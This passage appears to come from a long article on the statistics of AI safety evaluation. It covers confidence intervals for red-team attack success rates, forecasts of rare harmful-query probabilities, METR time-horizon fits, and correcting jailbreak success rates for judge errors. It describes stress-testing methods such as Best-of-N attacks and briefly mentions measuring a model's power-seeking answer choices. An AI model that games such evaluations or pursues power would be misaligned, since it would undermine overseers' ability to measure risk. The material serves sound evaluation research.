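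An interval for a true value is also too narrow for judging a later measurement. Kreutz and colleagues therefore define a *validation profile likelihood*, which adds the measurement error of the new experiment. Suppose the true ASR@1000 is 44% and the team checks this by making 1,000 attempts with each of 20 new prompts. With only 20 prompts, the observed ASR@1000 would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a result slightly outside the prediction interval would not prove the model wrong.

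The 95% confidence level applies to one prediction at a time. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in the preprint of that paper, point out that intervals for several predictions from one data set are statistically dependent. A team that calculates separate intervals for ASR@10, ASR@100 and ASR@1000 cannot be 95% confident that all three contain their true values. An unlucky arrangement of successes is likely to make several intervals miss their true values at once.

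### What other diagnostics find in the same data

Several other methods of checking a fit take less work than profiling. The table applies five of them to A and B.

| Method | ASR@1000 for A | ASR@1000 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Profile likelihood | 33% to 100% | 0.75% to 72% |
| Curvature at the best fit | 100%, with almost no uncertainty | −13% to 35% |
| Resampling the prompts | near 100% in 96% of resamples, 0% in 4% | 0% to 41% |
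| Simulating from the best fit and refitting | near 100% in 80% of simulations, 0% in 5% | near 100% in 18% of simulations, 0% in 35% |
| Deleting one prompt | near 100%, whichever prompt goes | 0% without the successful prompt, about 15% without any other |
| Fixing α + β at 1, then at 100 | 38%, then over 99% | 16%, then over 99% |

The curvature result for B comes from the interval that Feng and colleagues propose for SABER. The second derivatives of the log-likelihood give α a standard error of 0.027, which is larger than the estimate of 0.020. The interval for α therefore includes impossible negative values, which produce the negative success rate. The upper limit is a more serious problem, because 35% is about half of the profile's 72%. If the analyst works with log α instead, the same formula gives 6% to 79%. Such a large difference from a change of scale is a warning that the curvature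 does not describe the likelihood well.

For A, the likelihood has no ordinary peak at which to measure curvature. A fitting program will keep raising α and β until it stops at some arbitrary pair where the surface is almost flat. Wieland and colleagues compare curvature and profile intervals for five parameters, one of which is a similar case. Someone looking only at its flat curvature would wrongly conclude that no amount of data would help, although the parameter is only practically non-identifiable. The curvature interval is too wide for one of the other parameters and too narrow for another.

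An analyst might respond to A by dropping the variation between prompts from the model, since the best fit contains none. Doing so produces the table's estimate of 100% with almost no uncertainty. Even a likelihood-ratio interval for the common rate, 0.75% to 7.6%, then translates into an ASR@1000 of 99.9% to 100%. The data are consistent with identical prompts, but they are also consistent with prompts that differ enough to bring ASR@1000 down to 33%, a possibility the reduced model excludes by assumption.

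### Why resampling and simulation can mislead

After a run with no successes, the bootstrap can only draw more zeros. It has a less obvious version of the same problem with A. No prompt in A succeeded twice, so no prompt in any resample does either. Every resample with at least one success therefore implies that the prompts are alike and ASR@1000 is near 100%. The remaining 4% of resamples contain no successes and give 0%. A 95% percentile interval would be 0% to 100%, but a 90% interval would have almost no width.

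For B, 36% of the resamples leave out the one successful prompt. The rest contain at least one copy of it, and the upper limit of 41% is the estimate from a resample with three copies. The bootstrap misses values between 41% and 72% because the data contain no prompts that succeeded once or twice in five attempts, and resampling can't add any.

More resamples would not solve this, because the bootstrap intervals that Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable already used 10,000 per data set. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations that included data with mostly zeros and small samples of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and for paired yes-or-no data none reached the stated coverage even with 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, kept its coverage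 for numerical scores, but its intervals became unnecessarily wide. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

Simulating new data from the fitted model can produce patterns that the original data lack, and the results show why a team should not trust its estimate of 14%. When the best fit for B generates the data, 35% of the simulated tests contain no successes and give an estimate of 0%. Another 18% contain successes but no prompt that succeeds twice, and give an estimate near 100%.

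However, the spread of these estimates is not a good confidence interval. It shows how the estimates would vary if the best fit were true, but the team needs to know which other values could have produced its data. The middle 95% of the simulated estimates for B runs from 0% to almost 100%, even though B is strong evidence against a pool in which nearly every prompt eventually works. Simulations from A's best fit also leave out any differences between prompts that the best fit lacks.

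### Deleting a prompt or changing the prior

Deleting one prompt at a time and refitting takes little effort and works well for B. The estimate drops to zero when the successful prompt is removed, so the whole result depends on that prompt. The test fails for A, where the estimate stays near 100% whichever prompt the analyst removes. A's uncertainty comes from having only three successes, each on a different prompt, rather than from any single prompt, and removing one success still leaves two on different prompts.

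Changing the prior can expose the problem in both data sets. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a model in which each group has its own Beta-distributed rate. Their prior for α + β has a mean of 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Fixing α + β at that mean and fitting the average rate gives an ASR@1000 of 38% for A and 16% for B. Fixing it at 100, which assumes that the prompts are nearly alike, gives over 99% for both. A contains so little information about variation that the assumption determines the result. B does contain some, and its log-likelihood at α + β = 100 is about 4.5 below the maximum, but an analyst who saw only the estimate would not notice the poor fit.

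A supposedly neutral prior does not avoid this dependence. The likelihood for A levels off as α and β increase together, so a flat prior without upper limits gives no valid posterior. If the analyst adds upper limits, the answer depends on those limits. Wieland and colleagues warn that an informative prior can make a sampling program converge while hiding the non-identifiability, and they recommend such priors only when they rest on real prior knowledge. For a red team, that could be the variation between prompts measured in a similar test.

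Comparing several priors is therefore worthwhile, but the analyst has to think of the right ones. Computing the profile likelihood involves searching all pairs of α and β for each value of ASR@1000, so it reveals alternative explanations that the analyst hasn't thought of.

### When the threshold is wrong

The profile likelihood curve is exact, but its cut-off of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory and is only approximate with three successes.

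After 100 trials with no successes, the cut-off gives an upper limit of 1.9% on a common rate, compared with 3.0% for the exact one-sided bound. Even a common rate of 1.9% implies that practically every prompt would succeed within 1,000 attempts, so the profile interval for ASR@1000 extends from zero to almost 100%.

Tönsing, Steiert and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio test statistic for the finite-sample case*, checked the usual threshold on 19 published biological models with more than 750 parameters in total. They simulated 500 data sets from each model's best fit, then refitted each data set twice for every parameter, once with all parameters free and once with that parameter fixed at its true value. At the 95% level, the usual threshold was too low for about half of the parameters, which made their intervals too narrow. Intervals for practically non-identifiable parameters tended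 to be too wide instead. These results show that the usual threshold needs checking, but the proportions may not carry over to counts of rare successes, because the biological models have continuous measurements and many more parameters.

Tönsing and colleagues also propose a more cautious threshold. They assume only that twice the gap has the same mean and variance as a chi-squared distribution, 1 and 2, rather than that it follows the distribution itself. By Cantelli's inequality, twice the gap then exceeds 7.16 at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of its distribution. Halving 7.16 gives a cut-off of 3.58 for the gap, in place of 1.92.

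With the cautious threshold, the interval becomes 16% to 100% for A and 0.14% to 97% for B. After 100 trials with no successes, the upper limit on a common rate becomes 3.5%. The developer with a 20% limit on ASR@1000 can no longer decide even from A. Because this conclusion depends on the threshold, the developer should treat A as inconclusive until a better calculation settles it.

### Best fits on a boundary

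The theory behind the threshold also requires the true parameters to lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge. The correlation between attempts cannot be negative, and A's best fit has a correlation of exactly zero. If the true correlation is also zero, the estimate rises above zero by chance in only some tests. In the others, it stays at zero, and the gap in likelihood between the best fit and the true parameters is smaller than usual.

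The standard correction for checking whether the correlation is zero lowers the 95% cut-off from 1.92 to 1.35. It assumes a test large enough that, if the true correlation is zero, the estimate is zero half the time. A test of 20 prompts with five attempts each is too small for the correction to be accurate. If every prompt had a success rate of 3%, only 16% of such tests would contain a prompt that succeeded more than once. In the other 84%, the estimated correlation would be zero. The correction also doesn't apply directly to the lower limit of 33% for A, because an ASR@1000 of 33% requires prompts with different success rates.

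Kreutz and colleagues recommend simulating the threshold when the large-sample assumptions fail. To check the limit of 33%, the analyst would take the best-fitting pair for that value, about α = 0.068 and β = 3.2, and simulate thousands of tests with 20 prompts and five attempts per prompt. The analyst would fit each simulated test twice, with ASR@1000 fixed at 33% and with it free to vary, and record the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The 95th percentile of these gaps replaces 1.92 as the threshold at 33%. If A's own gap is larger than this threshold, the interval excludes 33%. Otherwise, the analyst tests a lower value.

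Tönsing and colleagues needed about 250,000 hours of processor time for their 19 models, but a two-parameter model fitted to 20 counts needs very little. The simulated cut-off is still approximate, because other pairs of α and β also give an ASR@1000 of 33% and may need a different cut-off. Repeating the simulation for a few of those pairs and using the largest cut-off reduces the risk that the interval is too narrow.

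## Extrapolating to rarer prompts and harder tasks

The team with 20 prompts had to predict the result of 1,000 attempts from five attempts. Many safety forecasts extrapolate further. A developer tests 1,000 prompts and then serves millions, or tests hacking tasks that take a person a day but worries about tasks that take a month. In each case, the analyst fits a curve to the available data and extends it beyond the range of those data.

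An extrapolation can be wrong because the curve has the wrong shape, or because the data constrain its slope so weakly that curves with very different forecasts fit equally well. Only the second is a problem of practical identifiability, but a forecast can have both problems.

### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

Suppose a developer knows the elicitation probability of each of 1,000 test queries and expects 100,000 queries after release. The riskiest of the 100,000 is probably not among the 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes a way to forecast how risky that query will be, assuming both sets of queries come from the same source.

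1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand −1.93, and 50% a score of 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test queries that score at least as high. For the tenth highest of 1,000, that share is 1%.
4. Fit a straight line by least squares, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative because few queries have high scores.
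5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. If it is the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores.

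The paper's reason for expecting the Gumbel family is an analogy with language model training, where the log of the prediction error falls steadily as the log of compute rises. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The analogy is plausible but not a proof, so the method's support comes mainly from tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

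For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For each query, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing a key fact about the substance. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

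The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, and were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores (and so a log-normal one to −ln p), was off by 2.4 powers of ten on average. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

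Some of the forecasts behind those averages were very far off. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 2,000.

Another experiment helps separate the two kinds of error. The researchers forecast how often a query's probability of producing a key word, once the model had begun the fixed sentence, would exceed a high threshold such as 50%. They repeated each forecast with 1,000 randomly chosen test sets and also averaged the forecasts.

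| Method | Average error of single forecasts (powers of ten) | Error after averaging over test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the ten highest scores | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Log-normal fit to all scores | 3.66 | 3.45 |

Averaging removes most of the random variation from the choice of test queries. It halves the error of the straight line, so about half of that error came from an imprecisely estimated slope. The log-normal error hardly changes, because hundreds of ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail and give that method the wrong curve. Both methods are consistent with extreme value theory, since normal distributions also have Gumbel maxima in the limit. A developer usually has only one test set, however, so the first column shows the error to expect in practice.

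In another test, the researchers varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recorded how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. When they combined ten questions into one score, the log-normal forecasts had a slightly smaller average error in probability than the straight line (0.056 against 0.073), but a larger error on a logarithmic scale.

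### Why ten points leave the slope loose

Suppose that the tail really is a perfect straight line, so that no part of the error comes from its shape. In terms of probabilities, the line is then

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−s)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, c is a constant, and s = −1/a measures how fast risk grows with the number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest probability is one in a million and the estimate of s is 0.15. If the tail is straight, the most precise unbiased estimate of s is the average amount by which the nine highest scores exceed the tenth. This estimate has a relative standard error of 1/√9, or about 33%, and the 95% interval for s runs from 0.086 to 0.33.

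| Value of s | Q(1,000) | Q(100,000) | Q(10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 (lower limit) | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 0.15 (estimate) | 0.006% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.33 (upper limit) | 0.15% | 24% | 73% |

The developer's forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.7%, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.05% to 24%. Even this range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the tenth score marked exactly the top 1% of all queries. A least-squares line is also less precise than the estimate used here.

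When plotted, the ten points often look straight even if the estimated slope is far off, because sorting makes them always descend and neighbouring points share random error. Regression software that treats the points as independent will understate the standard error.

Fitting the line to the top 100 scores would cut the relative standard error of s to about 10%, but it could increase the error from assuming a straight line, because some of those scores may be too low for that assumption to hold. A larger test set helps reduce both errors, since its ten highest scores are further out in the tail and closer to the target. In the main test, going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the straight line's average error from 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3, while the log-normal error only fell from 2.4 to 2.3.

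*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set and that the set may be too small to show the extreme tail. It leaves uncertainty intervals to later work. It suggests that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation than the ones it tested, which covered at most about three powers of ten. The table gives reason to doubt this, because the same ten points are consistent with both 0.6% and 73% for ten million queries.

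The line's shape also becomes harder to trust over that distance. On any such line, Q(n) approaches 100% as n grows, so the method assumes that some query, if rare enough, would work nearly every time. If a filter blocked four fifths of harmful outputs at random, no query's success probability could exceed 20%, but ten scores far below that limit would not reveal it.

A red team with a few hundred trials usually can't use the method. The method needs at least ten queries with estimated probabilities above zero, because a query with no successes has a score of minus infinity. In the main test, the researchers could read tiny probabilities directly from the model. When they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed 100 responses per query, and 500 for some substances. These forecasts were good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much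 higher than in the main test and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

### Forecasts that stop at the worst observed prompt

An analyst can avoid choosing a tail curve by assuming that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and estimated each one's probability of a harmful response, using a sampling method that needs relatively few responses. They used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most τ, then

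P(at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

They report that these forecasts approximated the actual risks well at different thresholds. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the forecasts required little extrapolation. Most requests probably also had rewordings in both sets, so the deployment queries were less novel than a real user's would be.

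The formula assigns zero probability to risks above the highest one observed. Suppose one query in 5,000 has a risk above some threshold τ. A test set of 2,318 queries, the size used here, would contain no such query 63% of the time. In that case F(τ) would equal 1, and the formula would forecast a zero chance of such a query among any number of new ones, although the true chance of at least one among the other 5,407 is 66%. Angell and colleagues mention extreme value theory as a way to extrapolate further but do not rely on it in their forecasts.

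### Infinite estimates for harder tasks

Extrapolating to harder tasks raises a similar problem. Researchers usually model success rate as a logistic function of difficulty, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for easy tasks to near zero for hard ones. The best-known use of this curve in AI evaluation is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of measurements published by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR gives AI models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert.

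In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the AI model has a 50% chance of success, and β is the slope. If the tasks are dangerous, such as breaking into a network, the curve gives a risk rate for each level of difficulty.

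Suppose an evaluator runs one trial each of tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours.

| Results, from shortest to longest | Best-fitting slope β | Best-fitting horizon h | 95% profile interval for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, fail, pass, fail, fail | 1.75 | 5.7 hours | no limit on either side |
| pass, pass, pass, fail, fail, fail | infinite | anything between 4 and 8 hours | 2.6 to 12 hours |
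| all passed | not determined | anything above 32 hours | 20 hours upwards, with no upper limit |

When the AI model passes every easy task and fails every hard one, which statisticians call *separation*, a steeper curve always fits better. With h at 5.7 hours, the log-likelihood is −2.00 for a slope of 1, −0.34 for a slope of 5 and −0.06 for a slope of 10. It approaches zero, its maximum, only as the curve becomes a vertical drop. The horizon still has a finite interval because the passes and failures limit it on both sides.

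When the AI model passes every task, the estimated horizon has no upper limit. Even with the slope fixed at 1, the log-likelihood keeps rising with the horizon, from −1.53 at 32 hours to −0.57 at 100 hours and −0.06 at 1,000 hours. Borrowing the slope from other AI models would determine the horizon in the second row but would not give an upper limit here.

The row with mixed results has finite estimates for both parameters, but a flat curve with a 50% success rate at every length has a log-likelihood only 1.68 lower. Six trials therefore cannot rule out any horizon.

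Software may return ordinary-looking numbers in all three cases, especially if it penalizes steep curves. This common precaution guarantees a finite answer, but the answer depends on the penalty. For the second row, the penalty METR's model used to include gives a slope of 2.3, and one a tenth as strong gives 5.3. METR regarded its penalty as a mistake and removed its effect in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

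### Time horizons near the end of the test

Real AI models have come close to passing every task in METR's suite, which had about 230 in early 2026, none longer than 30 hours. Three of METR's published estimates show how the intervals changed as AI models approached that limit. METR gave the interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in an evaluation report and repeated the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

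| AI model | 50% time horizon | Reported interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower limits stay at roughly the same distance from the estimates, but the upper limits move farther away. The table's last row, in which the AI model passes every task, shows a more extreme version of this. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated benchmark. The interval's upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on assuming that the logistic curve continues beyond all the data.

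METR bootstraps these intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. Some resamples omit many of the long tasks that the AI model failed, which sharply raises the fitted horizon. If an AI model failed no tasks, the bootstrap would break down, as it does after a run with no successes.

More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the information comes from new tasks, just as it comes from new prompts rather than repeated attempts on one prompt. METR (2026) therefore raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, which narrowed the intervals for recent AI models. But AI models soon became too capable for the larger suite to measure well. The interval for Opus 4.6 already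 comes from that suite, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Performance has also become hard to measure on a different suite, whose tasks AI models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturates this suite, so its time horizon can only be placed roughly between eight minutes and an hour.

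### When the logistic curve is wrong

The intervals in the table assume that the logistic curve is correct, but METR found a clear sign that it is not. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. A shallower curve can cross 50% further to the right.

METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this strictly improved the record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. More attempts would not remove this error, because the fit uses one slope to describe both careless slips on easy tasks and real limits on hard ones.

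METR also tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35%, while the choice of tasks often shifted them by a factor of two in either direction. This suggests that, for the 50% horizon, loosely fixed parameters cause more error than the choice of curve or fitting method. Giving all AI models the same slope best predicted the results on held-out tasks, which suggests that one AI model's results are too few to estimate its own slope well.

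The choice of curve matters more further from the data. METR's logistic fit for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50% on tasks of 12 hours. The Cauchy curve, which METR also tried, approaches zero more slowly. If it passes through the same two points, the two curves give these success rates for much longer tasks.

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Cauchy curve |
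|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 hours | 7% | 12% |
| 10,000 hours | 1.8% | 7.9% |

A developer worried about a small chance of success at a very hard and dangerous task would get estimates that differ by more than a factor of four. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

The measure of difficulty can also be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The estimated difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates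 predicted held-out results better than the standard ones, but using a flexible curve instead of a logistic one adds no information about tasks longer than any in the suite.

The human times are also uncertain, particularly for long tasks, where METR often has to rely on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

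The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. If METR used stronger people for harder tasks, that could also distort the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. The data therefore determine the growth rate better than the length of the horizons, but a developer needs the length to decide whether a particular AI model can carry out a month-long attack.

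## Judge errors and imperfect elicitation

Most of the calculations so far assume that the team knows which trials succeeded. But a team with thousands of outputs to read usually leaves this to a judge, often another language model, and judges make mistakes. The attack method may also fail to elicit behaviour that the model is capable of. Either problem can make a risk rate structurally unidentifiable, so that no number of trials would reveal it.

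### One flag rate, three unknowns

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful output. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. (Many authors report the *specificity* instead, which is 1 − f.) If the risk rate is p, the share of all outputs that the judge flags is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for diagnostic tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. Suppose a judge flags 12 of 1,000 outputs, or 1.2%. Every row below predicts exactly that flag rate.

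| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Risk rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.33% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 10% | 0% | 12% |
| any value | 1.2% | 0% |

The likelihood depends on the three unknowns only through q, so the profile likelihood for p is flat from 0 to 100%, however many outputs the judge labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Fisher matrix for outputs that only the judge has labelled. This 3×3 matrix has rank one, so the log-likelihood curves in only one direction out of three.

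### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knew s and f could solve the equation for p. Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + (s − f) × p, and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails when s equals f, because a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often gives no information about the risk rate.

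To estimate s and f, the team needs a *calibration set* of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The fraction of harmful outputs that the judge flags estimates s, and the fraction of harmless outputs it flags estimates f. Unlimited labels would determine both, so the calibration set makes p structurally identifiable as long as s and f differ.

A realistic calibration set may still leave p practically unidentifiable. Suppose the team assumes that the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and the judge flags two of 200 outputs that people have labelled harmless. The estimated false-positive rate is 1%, and the estimated risk rate is (0.012 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.22%. By this estimate, ten of the 12 flags are false alarms.

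The Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-positive rate, based on two false positives in 200 runs, is 0.12% to 3.6%. If the false-positive rate is 0.12%, the estimated risk rate is 1.2%. If it is 1.2% or more, false alarms alone can explain all 12 flags, and the estimated risk rate is zero or negative. The 200 labels are therefore consistent with any risk rate from zero to 1.2%. This range is too narrow because it ignores chance variation in the number of flags. The profile likelihood accounts for both sources of error and gives an interval from zero to 1.6%. A risk rate of zero has a log-likelihood only 0.03 below the maximum.

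Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize Rogan and Gladen's estimator because it often gives negative values and treats the test's accuracy as known. Rogan and Gladen also proposed an interval that allows for estimated accuracy, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

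At low risk rates, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. In the example, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 50% would raise the estimate from 0.22% to 0.41%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead would raise the estimate to 0.78%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that splits the estimate's variance by source. In the example, about four fifths of the variance comes from having only 200 harmless outputs in the calibration set. The paper also derives the best split of a labelling budget, which here would be about 26 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

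Perfect knowledge of the judge would not be enough either. With a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, a risk rate of 0.22% adds two flags per 1,000 outputs to the ten false alarms. The team would need about 10,000 outputs before that excess reached two standard errors. In general, the requirement is

n ≈ 4f(1 − f) / ((s − f) × p)²

The number of outputs needed grows with the inverse square of the risk rate, so a behaviour ten times rarer needs 100 times as many. At a risk rate of one in 10,000, this judge would need about five million outputs. A perfect judge would almost certainly find at least one success in 30,000.

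Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies and got 50 positive results. After criticism, they published a revised interval of 0.7% to 1.8% for the share of people infected. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) compares this with Bayesian analyses that gave 0.3% to 2.1%. Its own results agree with either interval only if the test's actual false-positive rate was close to the estimated 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allows for uncertainty in the test's accuracy and gives an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%.

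### How often judges are wrong about attacks

A false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic for red teaming. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with several methods and had people check 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted any attempt to comply as harmful, including instructions that would not have worked.

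The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced selection of these outputs. On average the judges did little better than chance, and one correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests. These figures overstate how often judges err across a whole test, because the selection contained only outputs that a judge had already flagged and so left out most refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. For the same reason, the study could not measure how many harmful outputs the first judge missed.

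The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. For a rate per output, the flag rate times the precision equals s × p, where s is the share of harmful outputs the judge flags and p is the true rate of harmful outputs. The corrected figure is therefore still too low if the judge misses harmful outputs.

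Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to false alarms because it tries up to 10,000 variations of each request and counts a single flag as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and its errors are independent, 10,000 attempts at a request that never produces harmful output have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. The same error rate would hardly affect a test with one attempt per request.

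Judges can also miss harmful outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports low sensitivity for language models acting as judges. The researchers had not tuned the judges' instructions, so the wording may explain part of the low sensitivity.

### Corrected estimates in recent studies

Lee and colleagues tested their version of the correction on simulated data. They gave the judge a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and used 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on raw flag rates almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates tested.

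They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. Using a tenth of the human votes for calibration, they removed most of the bias, and their intervals covered the true win rates at least 95% of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they considered would have given a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly.

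By their formula, rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a judge correctly labels 99% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones, then even with an unlimited number of judge-labelled outputs, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. For a risk rate of 0.1%, the team would do better to spend its labelling budget on reading outputs from the test itself.

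In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) present a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a stated limit. The test certifies a model if the judge flags a low enough share of its outputs, and it becomes stricter when the calibration set is small. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, it kept the chance of certifying an unsafe model near 5%. It was less likely to certify a safe model than an ideal version given the judge's exact error rates, a loss they call the "oracle gap".

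Feng, Shen and colleagues describe the 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled failures. If the failure rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 labels contains one failure on average, and 37% of such samples contain none, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The researchers acknowledge that their approximations may break down for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for these cases.

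*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating s and f. It takes the flag rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and human labels in a random sample of outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. When the behaviour is rare, however, it can still be less precise than using the human labels alone. With the error rates in the example and 200 randomly chosen outputs labelled, its variance is more than five times as large. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving less weight to an uninformative judge. But 200 random outputs would contain only 0.45 harmful ones on average, so no weighting could make the estimate precise.

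A red team can deliberately add harmful examples to its calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered estimates, which require the calibration set and the test to contain the same share of harmful outputs. The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't have this problem, as long as the judge has the same s and f in both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. He had two judges grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

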